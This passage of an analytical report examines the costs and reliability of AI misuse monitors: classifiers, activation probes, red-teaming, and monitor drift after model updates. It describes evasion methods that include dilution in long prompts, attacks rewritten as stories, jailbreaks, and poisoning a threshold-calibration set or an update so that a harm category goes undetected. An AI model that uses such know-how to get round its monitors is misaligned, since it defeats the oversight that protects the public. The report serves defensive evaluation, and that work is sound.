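A cheaper classifier saves money only if it stops attacks at least as well as a more expensive one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries because some designs received far more attacks than others.

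The final system has the best record on this measure, but the counts are very small. If it were as easy to break as the cascade, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were as easy to break as the old pair, the chance would have been about 12%. The team also changed the bounties and half of the questions between campaigns. The results are good evidence that the probe did not make the system much weaker, but only slight evidence that the probe made it stronger.

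Attackers also needed more time against the newer systems. Four attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and took 27 hours to develop on average. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding any such attack, though its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. A bounty programme doesn't attract every capable attacker. No participant found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with a lot of work and automated tools.

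### How much traffic pays for the engineering

To calculate the break-even point, let one unit be the computing needed to serve one exchange without safeguards, and assume that the old pair adds 0.237 units, as in 2025. The exchange classifier then adds 0.356 units, the cascade 0.066 and the final system 0.008. If the engineering for a change costs F units and the change saves S units per exchange, it breaks even after F/S exchanges.

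| Change | Saving per exchange | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier to cascade | 0.290 | 3.5 × F |
| Cascade to probe design | 0.058 | 17 × F |
| Old pair to probe design | 0.229 | 4.4 × F |
| Removing the remaining overhead | 0.008 | 120 × F |

The probe's eightfold reduction saved only a fifth as much computing as the 5.4-fold reduction before it, because there was less left to save. If the whole redesign, from the old pair of classifiers to the probe, cost $2 million (an invented figure), it would pay for itself by the time Anthropic had spent about $8.7 million on serving Claude. That is about 130 million exchanges at Sonnet's 2025 list prices, and probably more in practice, since Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower.

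Reducing computing costs further would save little. If an exchange costs 6.7 cents, the final classifiers add about 0.06 cents. They refuse one exchange in 2,000, so refusals cost more than computing if each one loses Anthropic more than about $1.10 in business. For the 2025 system, that threshold was about $4.

Red-teaming is also part of the build cost. At $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours come to about $174,000. Much of the other work carries over when Anthropic updates Claude, because the constitution, the synthetic data and the large classifier all deal with text. The probe needs retraining, and since it supplies about half of the final score, the new version needs new thresholds and at least some new red-teaming. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues consider regular red-teaming by people essential, because a team that relies on automated tests can end up with a system that does well only on those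 tests. Anthropic says US and UK government testers each examined several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

Even if all 1,736 hours recurred with every release, they would cost no more than having people review about 35,000 exchanges at $5 each. Most of this expense doesn't affect the choice between the old design and the new one, because both need red-teaming. The new design adds only the work of maintaining the probe.

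Outsiders can't complete the calculation for Anthropic because the papers give no figures for staff time, the computing used in training, the total bounties paid in the later campaigns, or the number of exchanges Claude handles. They also don't estimate what a missed attack would cost.

### Repairs between model updates

The break-even formula includes upkeep costs only when the model changes, but a classifier can need repairs while the model stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic built a new classifier for its model Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The missed attack probably cost Anthropic far more than the repair.

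False alarms also lead to repairs. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and this "safety margin" is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity. Each false alarm does less harm than a refusal would, because a weaker model answers the user instead. Even so, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards in August and cut blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

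Someone also has to check that the classifiers are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging on platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to Claude. Anthropic then ran another model over everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Regularly testing each platform with a known harmful prompt would have cost very little and would probably have revealed the fault much sooner.

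Anthropic's newest monitor needs less upkeep of this kind, but it costs more per conversation than a probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of a conversation right after it responds. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the only extra work is a short instruction and a few tokens of output. A new model doesn't require refitting a probe, and the judgements should improve as the models do. With Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both miss. But self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

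## Google's probes for Gemini

Checking a prompt with a probe costs almost nothing, but a developer first has to collect labelled data, find a design that works and test it. Kramár and colleagues describe this work for probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's LLMs. Such requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini services.

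### Training and running a probe

The team trains its probes on activations from the layer halfway through Gemini, which give a list of numbers x_j for each token j of a labelled prompt. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·x_j + b, where the sum runs over the tokens j = 1, …, n

The list w holds one weight for each number in x_j, and w·x_j multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount, and a standard formula then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights in 1,000 small steps until attacks come out close to 1 and harmless prompts close to 0.

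The team then sets a threshold, and the probe flags every prompt that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so the team picks the threshold that minimises a weighted error on prompts it kept out of the training data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2.

### Why long prompts defeat an average

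Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short request in a long one. If each of the request's 50 tokens scores +8 and each token of harmless code scores −2, a probe that averages the scores gives −1.9994 for the request inside 900,000 tokens of code, compared with −2 for the code alone. No practical threshold can separate the two. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

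An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token. But even if it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a code token, the 50 harmful tokens make up only 5% of the weighted average. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, because the surrounding code can't dilute the +8. But each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe of this type missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

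The probe the team selected for further tests combines the two ideas. It calculates an attention-weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these as the score. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a harmful request still fills several whole windows and so can still produce a high score.

The table compares this probe with others and with three Gemini models that read and judge the prompt. The "rewritten attacks" are requests that an LLM has disguised as part of a story.

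| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
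| Best probe from automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

### The build costs

Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The final training set has 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Validation and testing used more than 65,000 prompts, about twenty times as many.

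Most of the test prompts were cheap because they came from user traffic or from programs that applied known jailbreaks to existing attacks. About 1,400 were short attacks that experts had labelled. At an assumed $10 a label, labelling all the short attacks would cost about $33,000. The team also made 2,147 long attack prompts but excluded 1,711 from testing because the same requests appeared in the training data.

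Training starts from random weights, so probes of the same design vary in quality. The team therefore trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Repeating the training was a worse use of computing than looking for a better design. For the selected probe, the repeated runs lowered the weighted error from about 2.7% for a typical run to 2.6%. Replacing the linear probe with the best design lowered the error of a typical run from 6.4% to 2.5%.

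Google also used AlphaEvolve to search for designs automatically. AlphaEvolve has an LLM repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The best of the roughly 2,500 designs it tried was about as good as the team's own, which came out ahead in 51% of simulated comparisons. The search also took staff time. Some early gains came from lucky starting weights rather than better designs. When the team used AlphaEvolve to write attacks, it produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring counted each crash as a successful attack.

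Long prompts were the largest avoidable expense. If a model has 5,000 activations per token and each takes two bytes, a million-token prompt fills 10 gigabytes. A training set of such prompts doesn't fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to write special software to move the data in and out. Training an attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone.

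The extra training lowered the attention probe's error from 3.53% to 2.38%. The selected probe reached 2.64% without training on long prompts, so the better design alone achieved about three quarters of the improvement. The team still needed long prompts to test whether the new design worked.

Saving activations also reduced the compute needed for the search. Once Gemini had processed the short prompts, the team could store the activations on disk and train every later probe on a small machine, without running Gemini again.

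### How many labelled examples a probe needs

A developer can train a first version of a probe on artificial data. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label example conversations, then trained a probe on them to recognise high-stakes situations. The probe improved noticeably when they added 32 labelled conversations, half of them high-stakes, from the settings where they tested it. With more of these conversations, it outperformed the best LLM that worked from written instructions. The artificial data still helped when the team had 256 labelled conversations from the test settings.

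Labelling 32 conversations at $5 each costs $160, but finding 16 high-stakes ones in random traffic costs about $80,000 if one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. Harmless examples are nearly free by comparison, and they can make up for some of the shortage of high-stakes ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* that, on spam and honesty tasks, when positive examples are very scarce, adding many negative ones usually works better than training on equal numbers of each.

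At the other extreme, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on 1.04 million labelled passages. The probe has to find the harmful steps in long sessions where Beam, an LLM from Reflection AI, works as an agent. The team compared 648 combinations of design and training settings. Accuracy was still rising at a million passages, so how much data to buy depends on the value of further accuracy.

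Human labels would have cost $5.2 million at $5 a passage. Alfano and colleagues had an LLM label the passages instead. It answered a series of questions about each passage and left it unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. A probe trained on these labels also learns the LLM's mistakes. When the team read some of the probe's apparent false alarms, many looked like real harm that the labels had missed.

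### Accuracy compared with a language model

Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs over 10,000 times less per prompt than a check by an LLM. In the results table of their paper's fourth version, from February 2026, the selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro also does better than the probe, and only the small Flash-Lite does worse. The results for the two larger models contradict the caption to the main figure, where Kramár and colleagues write that their probes perform better than language models.

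Whether the probe or Flash ranks higher depends on how much a missed attack matters. An earlier version of the metric gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. With thresholds chosen for that weighting, the selected probe does better, scoring 0.88% to Flash's 1.32%, but it misses 70% of the rewritten attacks. The team increased the weight because so many attacks were getting through. A company would therefore prefer the probe if it cares mainly about false alarms and Flash if it worries more about missed attacks.

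The gap between 2.04% and 2.64% is also uncertain. Ordinary traffic is weighted so heavily that a few prompts can change the result. Flash flagged 6 of 812 long harmless prompts and the probe flagged 10, and the four extra flags account for more than a third of the gap. Applying the paper's method to the published error rates gives Flash a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.4%. The intervals for probes instead show how the result would change if the team trained another 100 probes and picked the best. These are also wide, and most methods in the cost comparison have overlapping intervals.

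Google also combined the probe with Flash in a cascade. It uses the probe's result when the score is clearly high or clearly low, and sends only the uncertain prompts to Flash, whereas Anthropic's cascade escalates everything its first check flags as suspicious. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, Google's cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, but the intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that it matched Flash.

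The size of the saving is less clear. If the probe is free, sending 8% of prompts to Flash gives a 12.5-fold saving. But in an appendix, Kramár and colleagues say the same cascade sends about 3% of prompts to Flash. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash received about 2% of prompts. Any of these would be a large saving, but a budget should not rely on the fiftyfold figure.

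Alfano and colleagues' newer probe compares better with LLMs. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the open model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Part of that lead comes from flagging more passages overall, since the probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages and Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. The two were almost level on whole sessions, where the probe caught 94.1% of harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe is therefore mainly better at locating the harm within a session, which matters if the developer wants to stop an agent partway through a task.

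### Running costs on live traffic

The 10,000-fold figure compares only the cost of computation, but a probe can also slow down a real service. Alfano and colleagues measured this on four GPUs (the chips that run the model) serving 64 users at once. When the probe shared those GPUs, the service produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate fifth GPU cut the loss in tokens per second to 0.6%. But five GPUs cost a quarter more than four, so each token became about 26% more expensive. The increase would be smaller if several servers could share the extra GPU.

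A 4.8% loss raises the cost of each token by about 5%. If checking with a second LLM doubles the cost of the service, a probe with this overhead is only about 20 times cheaper than that check. That is still a good saving, and better software may increase it.

The software is another build cost. An LLM server processes tokens from many users in the same batch, so the developer needs code that tracks which activations belong to which user and can stop the right user's response in time. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a library that does this for two widely used systems. Without such a library, each team has to modify its own serving code.

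A developer can avoid that work by running recorded conversations through the model again later. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much accuracy this would lose. They compared monitors trained on activations from the original run with monitors trained on reruns in which the wording, format or instructions differed slightly. The original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of these reruns. Reading activations live is therefore useful mostly because it saves compute and time, since a rerun repeats the model's computation and comes too late to block an answer.

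How much traffic a probe needs to recover its build cost depends on what it replaces. Google has not published the total cost of building its probes, so the table assumes $500,000, and $0.30 per million tokens read for an LLM check. It ignores upkeep and the cost of running the probe.

| Check the probe replaces | Cost per check | Prompts needed to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person, ten minutes | $5.00 | 100,000 |
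| An LLM, 900,000-token prompt | $0.27 | 1.9 million |
| An LLM, 2,000-token prompt | $0.0006 | 830 million |

A service with mostly short prompts needs enormous traffic before a probe is cheaper than an LLM check. A probe recovers its cost about 450 times faster on long prompts, but the simplest probes fail on them.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Real use can differ from the training data in ways other than prompt length. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an "emergency exit". It could also miss requests phrased in respectable words, such as one for advice on "responsible money laundering". Alfano and colleagues had real deployment data to train on, but their probe still did worse on it than on artificial data. At their stricter threshold, it caught 92% of harmful sessions from the artificial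 set and only 73% of those from deployment.

Attackers look for such gaps. To imitate them, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story. A second model checked that the answers were still harmful, because a rewrite can accidentally turn an attack into an innocent question. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreaks and 42.5% of the rewritten ones. Flash missed 8.7% of the first group and 20.7% of the second. Every method with a weighted error below 4% missed at least a fifth of the rewritten attacks.

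These attacks also took few resources to produce. Giving the attacking model up to ten rounds to learn from its failures worked no better than repeating the first round with fresh attempts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Alfano and colleagues report a more encouraging result from replaying attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had used successfully against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The agent had developed its attacks without any feedback from the probe, yet for 16 of the 88 harmful goals at least one successful attack went unflagged.

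Attacks like these can cancel the savings. The selected probe misses about 22 percentage points more of the rewritten attacks than Flash. If each miss costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, replacing Flash with the probe adds about $1,090 of expected damage per attack. The probe saves $0.0006 on a short prompt, so it would have to check about 1.8 million short prompts to offset that damage. A cascade helps only when the probe is unsure about the attack.

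## What model updates do to a finished monitor

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, according to its *Model versions*, and a probe fitted to the old model may give wrong results on the new one. The cost of a monitor over several releases therefore depends on how often the model changes, how often a change breaks the monitor, and how much work each repair takes.

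### How often models change

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company may retire each Claude model. For recent models this is one year after launch, so the list also shows when they launched. In 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February, 4.7 in April, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September, an average of 57 days apart. The three Opus models of 2025 came about twelve weeks apart, judging by the dates in their names. Across all its model lines, Anthropic launched 12 generally available models between 5 February and 9 November 2026.

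OpenAI has also released new models quickly, with GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. A year later, it was advising users of GPT-5 to switch to a version of GPT-6.1.

Old models stay in service after their successors arrive. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 after exactly a year, and GPT-5 shuts down in December 2026 after 16 months. In early December 2026, Anthropic was still serving 14 generally available models. A developer in that position would need 14 sets of probe weights and thresholds to put a probe on every model, and the cost of each set would be spread over only part of the traffic.

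Version numbers give little indication of how much a model has changed internally. A version increment, such as Opus 4.7 to 4.8, could involve anything from light fine-tuning to training from scratch, and Anthropic's list doesn't specify which. A model trained from scratch shares no weights with its predecessor. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can choose when to update it, and may keep a working monitor for years.

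### Why a text classifier moves more easily than a probe

A probe takes little compute to run because it reads a model's activations, but this also ties it to that model, since two models can represent the same idea with quite different activation patterns. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes unchanged between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes ran because the two models' activations are lists of the same length, but their results were no better than chance.

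A text classifier avoids this problem because it reads only text. It can still go out of date if users start asking for new things or the new model writes differently. It also takes more compute to run. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, timed a probe at 0.0037 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, and two small text classifiers at 42 and 158 milliseconds, or about 11,000 and 43,000 times as long. The classifiers were less accurate than the probe on prompts unlike their training data.

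### Accuracy after compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. Three sets of probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and a fourth to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

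Duan measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe below 0.70 unusable.

| Update | Tests | Large drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
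| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a compressed model (QLoRA) | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Whether the extra weights were kept separate or merged into the model made almost no difference to the probes. According to Duan, the gap between compression and fine-tuning exists because compression is meant to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning can change it.

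The type of monitor mattered as much as the type of update. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests for the personal-information probes, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the probes that distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. These figures include compression, which caused only 16 large drops. For fine-tuning alone, the personal-information probes must therefore have had large drops in at least 344 of 420 tests, or 82%. Some of the fine-tuning had changed how the models handle personal information, which probably contributed to the drops.

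The result is less certain than 2,520 tests would suggest, because they all come from 21 updated models, each tested with four monitors, six layers and five training runs. The merged and unmerged LoRA tests use the same six sets of extra weights, so the 43% describes six instances of fine-tuning. Another six could easily give 30% or 60%, but the difference from compression is too large to be explained by that variation.

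Probes that lost accuracy were usually easy to repair. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the models still contained the information, in a slightly different form. A developer can also recover it without any labels, through a method called realignment. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the new one, and fits a matrix A that converts the new activations x′ into an approximation of the old ones. The old probe, with weights w and constant b, then computes

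w·(Ax′) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe with weights Aᵀw. The developer can calculate these weights once, and the repaired probe takes no more compute to run than before.

In another 216 tests, 105 probes needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan's standard was lenient, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or lifted the probe above 0.70. But the personal-information probes far exceeded that standard. Their AUROC was originally 0.855, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861.

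### Thresholds that move when accuracy doesn't

AUROC measures how often a monitor scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold above which the monitor raises a flag. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed through 16 public updates of open models. The largest change came when Mistral 7B went from its base version, which only continues text, to its chat version. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.0058.

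A fairly small shift can do this. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a threshold T flags the share

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. A threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the mean flags 1%, and one 1.0 above flags about 15%. A rise of 1.3 standard deviations in the average score is therefore enough. Changes in the mean and the spread together accounted for the new false-positive rate, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90% of the 63 tests for which Shire and Kim had registered this prediction in advance.

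The fault raises false alarms from 10,100 to 151,200 per million harmless prompts. If a person reviews each one at $2.00, the bill rises from $20,200 to $302,400. A $5,000 recheck that catches the fault before launch pays for itself within about 17,700 prompts. In a cascade where an LLM reviews each flagged prompt for $0.0006, the fault raises the bill only from $6 to $91.

One update to Mistral's chat model had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. False alarms also fell by about 95%, so an operator who watched only the flags might have mistaken the update for an improvement. In a million prompts of which 1,000 are harmful, the probe would miss about 373 more than before. At $5,000 each, these misses would cost about $1.9 million, far more than the false alarms in the Mistral case above.

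Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons, including repeats of two updates on a second set of prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Most of the failures occurred when a base model became a chat model. In the four updates from one chat model version to another, the rate more than doubled once, fell sharply once and barely changed twice. Duan's accuracy criteria would not have flagged any of the 18.

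The two studies also differ on accuracy. In nine LoRA fine-tunings of Mistral 7B, Shire and Kim found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, but it may come from the choice of layer. They used the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan averaged over six layers, some of which a developer would never have chosen. If layer choice is the cause, 43% overstates how often a carefully built probe loses its accuracy. But a developer who checks only accuracy will miss most threshold faults.

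Short fine-tuning is no safer for a monitor than long fine-tuning. After only 25 steps of training on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Fine-tuning a model to make it safer may therefore disrupt the monitor more than fine-tuning it for office work.

### Resetting the threshold

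The remedy is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model, score them with the old probe, and choose a new threshold that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, that is the tenth-highest score. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. At 2,000 tokens per prompt and $3 per million tokens, running the 1,000 prompts costs $6.

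A single reset is less exact than those averages because it depends on ten prompts. In 95% of cases, the true false-positive rate after one reset will be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 stored prompts and the same target, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.3%. A reset also may not restore the old detection rate. For the base-to-chat update of Mistral 7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

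The stored prompts have to be harmless, because the few that score highest determine the new threshold. If an attacker slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts into the set of 1,000, they take the ten highest places and raise the threshold above every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A harmful prompt added by mistake does the same kind of damage on a smaller scale.

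Live traffic is a poor substitute for the same reason. Shire and Kim also tried resetting the threshold to its old percentile among the scores of unlabelled traffic. When the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. A monitor that recalibrates on live traffic will therefore become less strict when an attack begins.

The prompts should also resemble the ones the monitor will see. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of one collection of harmless prompts, and it flagged 31% of a second harmless collection that contained alarming words.

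Harmless prompts alone can't reveal every fault. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack worked in three of five attempts, while overall AUROC and the estimated false-positive rate looked normal. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed the attack. However, Shire and Kim added this check only after seeing the results, and it protects only while attackers don't know the prompts.

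### Moving a probe to a different model

Realignment also works between models from different companies. Alpman and Altun tested it on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using 600 ordinary sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activations to another's. On three tasks where the label depends only on the text, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC (the amount over 0.5) of probes trained directly on the new model. In spotting unsafe requests, for example, a moved probe scored 0.970 and a directly trained one 0.976, so the moved probe kept about 99%.

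The results were worse for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for one type of probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 for another. This is partly because a question that makes one model give in may have no effect on the next, so some of the old labels are wrong for the new model.

Moving a probe to a new model usually saves very little. Depending on the task, a moved probe did about as well as a new one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, which would cost $20 to $285 at $5 a label. Alpman and Altun conclude that retraining is inexpensive and usually preferable as long as the labelled texts are still available. Moving the probe makes sense when someone has deleted the texts, when privacy rules forbid sharing them, or when they belong to a supplier.

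Bakker and Louizos designed a probe to work across models from the start. They describe each text by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred fixed example texts. Any model can process the same examples, so a probe trained on these similarities can be used on any model. On average, it kept at least 85% of its above-chance AUROC on a new model without new labels. A probe developed on a 1-billion-parameter model worked almost as well on a 70-billion-parameter model as a probe trained directly on the larger model (0.948 compared with 0.960), which could make development much cheaper.

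This kind of portability has two drawbacks. The first is speed. The probe has to read every layer and compare each text with all the examples, which Alpman and Altun found took 6.9 milliseconds, compared with 0.0012 milliseconds for their own method. The second is that a moved probe sometimes fails, and nobody can tell without labelled examples to test it on. Bakker and Louizos took a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem and moved it to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, where its AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785.

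A probe needs less adjustment when the new model is related to the old one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the chat version, and the other had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test. At 35 degrees, the old direction still retains 82% of the separation, since cos 35° is 0.82.

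The probes also kept their faults. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, because they respond partly to the appearance of harm. Reusing a probe on the next model saves the work of building a new one but keeps these errors.

### What small open models can't show

None of these studies tested a frontier model, because outsiders can't read its activations. Most of the models had fewer than 13 billion parameters, and most of the fine-tuning was brief. A frontier developer may combine new data, a new architecture and months of further training in a single release. The 43% failure rate for LoRA on two small models is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of going from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, where the rate could be higher or lower.

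The monitors also differ. The probes in these tests are mostly simple ones that read a short prompt, whereas Google's take the highest score over many ten-token windows. An update that slightly raised the scores of ordinary text could cause a false alarm in any of the thousands of windows in a long prompt.

Strict thresholds may be more fragile. On the bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations multiplies the false-positive rate by about 7 if the target is 5%, by 15 if it is 1%, and by 36 if it is 0.1%. Shire and Kim observed the same tendency. In the case where the rate rose fifteenfold at a 1% target, it rose fivefold at 5%. A monitor that blocks customers directly needs a very low false-positive rate, so it is the most vulnerable to a small shift.

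For models of any size, a developer can't use AUROC to confirm that the false-positive rate has stayed the same, because AUROC contains no information about the threshold.

### The order of repairs

A developer can start with the cheapest step and stop once the monitor passes its tests. The computing costs below again assume prompts of 2,000 tokens at $3 per million tokens. They exclude staff time, which will usually cost much more.

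| Step | What it needs | What it fixes | Computing or labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Stored harmless prompts and labelled harmful ones | Nothing, but it reveals the fault | About $10 |
| Reset the threshold | The harmless scores from the recheck | Too many or too few flags | Close to zero |
| Realign | 1,000 unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Lost accuracy | About $12 |
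| Retrain | The old labelled texts, run through the new model | Lost accuracy | About $19 for a set the size of Google's |
| Relabel | New examples and people to label them | Labels that no longer apply | About $33,000 for 3,300 examples at $10 |

Duan recommends realigning probes by default and retraining only those that remain inaccurate. That order makes sense if retraining requires new labels. If the developer has kept the labelled texts, the two methods differ in cost by a few dollars, and retraining avoids the errors introduced by realignment's approximate conversion between models. Realignment also requires access to the old model, or activations saved from it.

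Either repair changes the scores, so the developer then has to reset the threshold. Duan's 111 successes were measured only by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. When Shire and Kim realigned activations and kept the old threshold, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method of fitting the conversion, and in 13 of 27 with another.

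A developer with dozens of monitors may not be able to recheck them all at once. Duan trained a program to predict which monitors would lose accuracy after a model update, using only facts known beforehand. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the monitors, the program found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing. It is useful for deciding which monitors to recheck first, but Duan warns against using it in place of a recheck.

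### What the upkeep comes to

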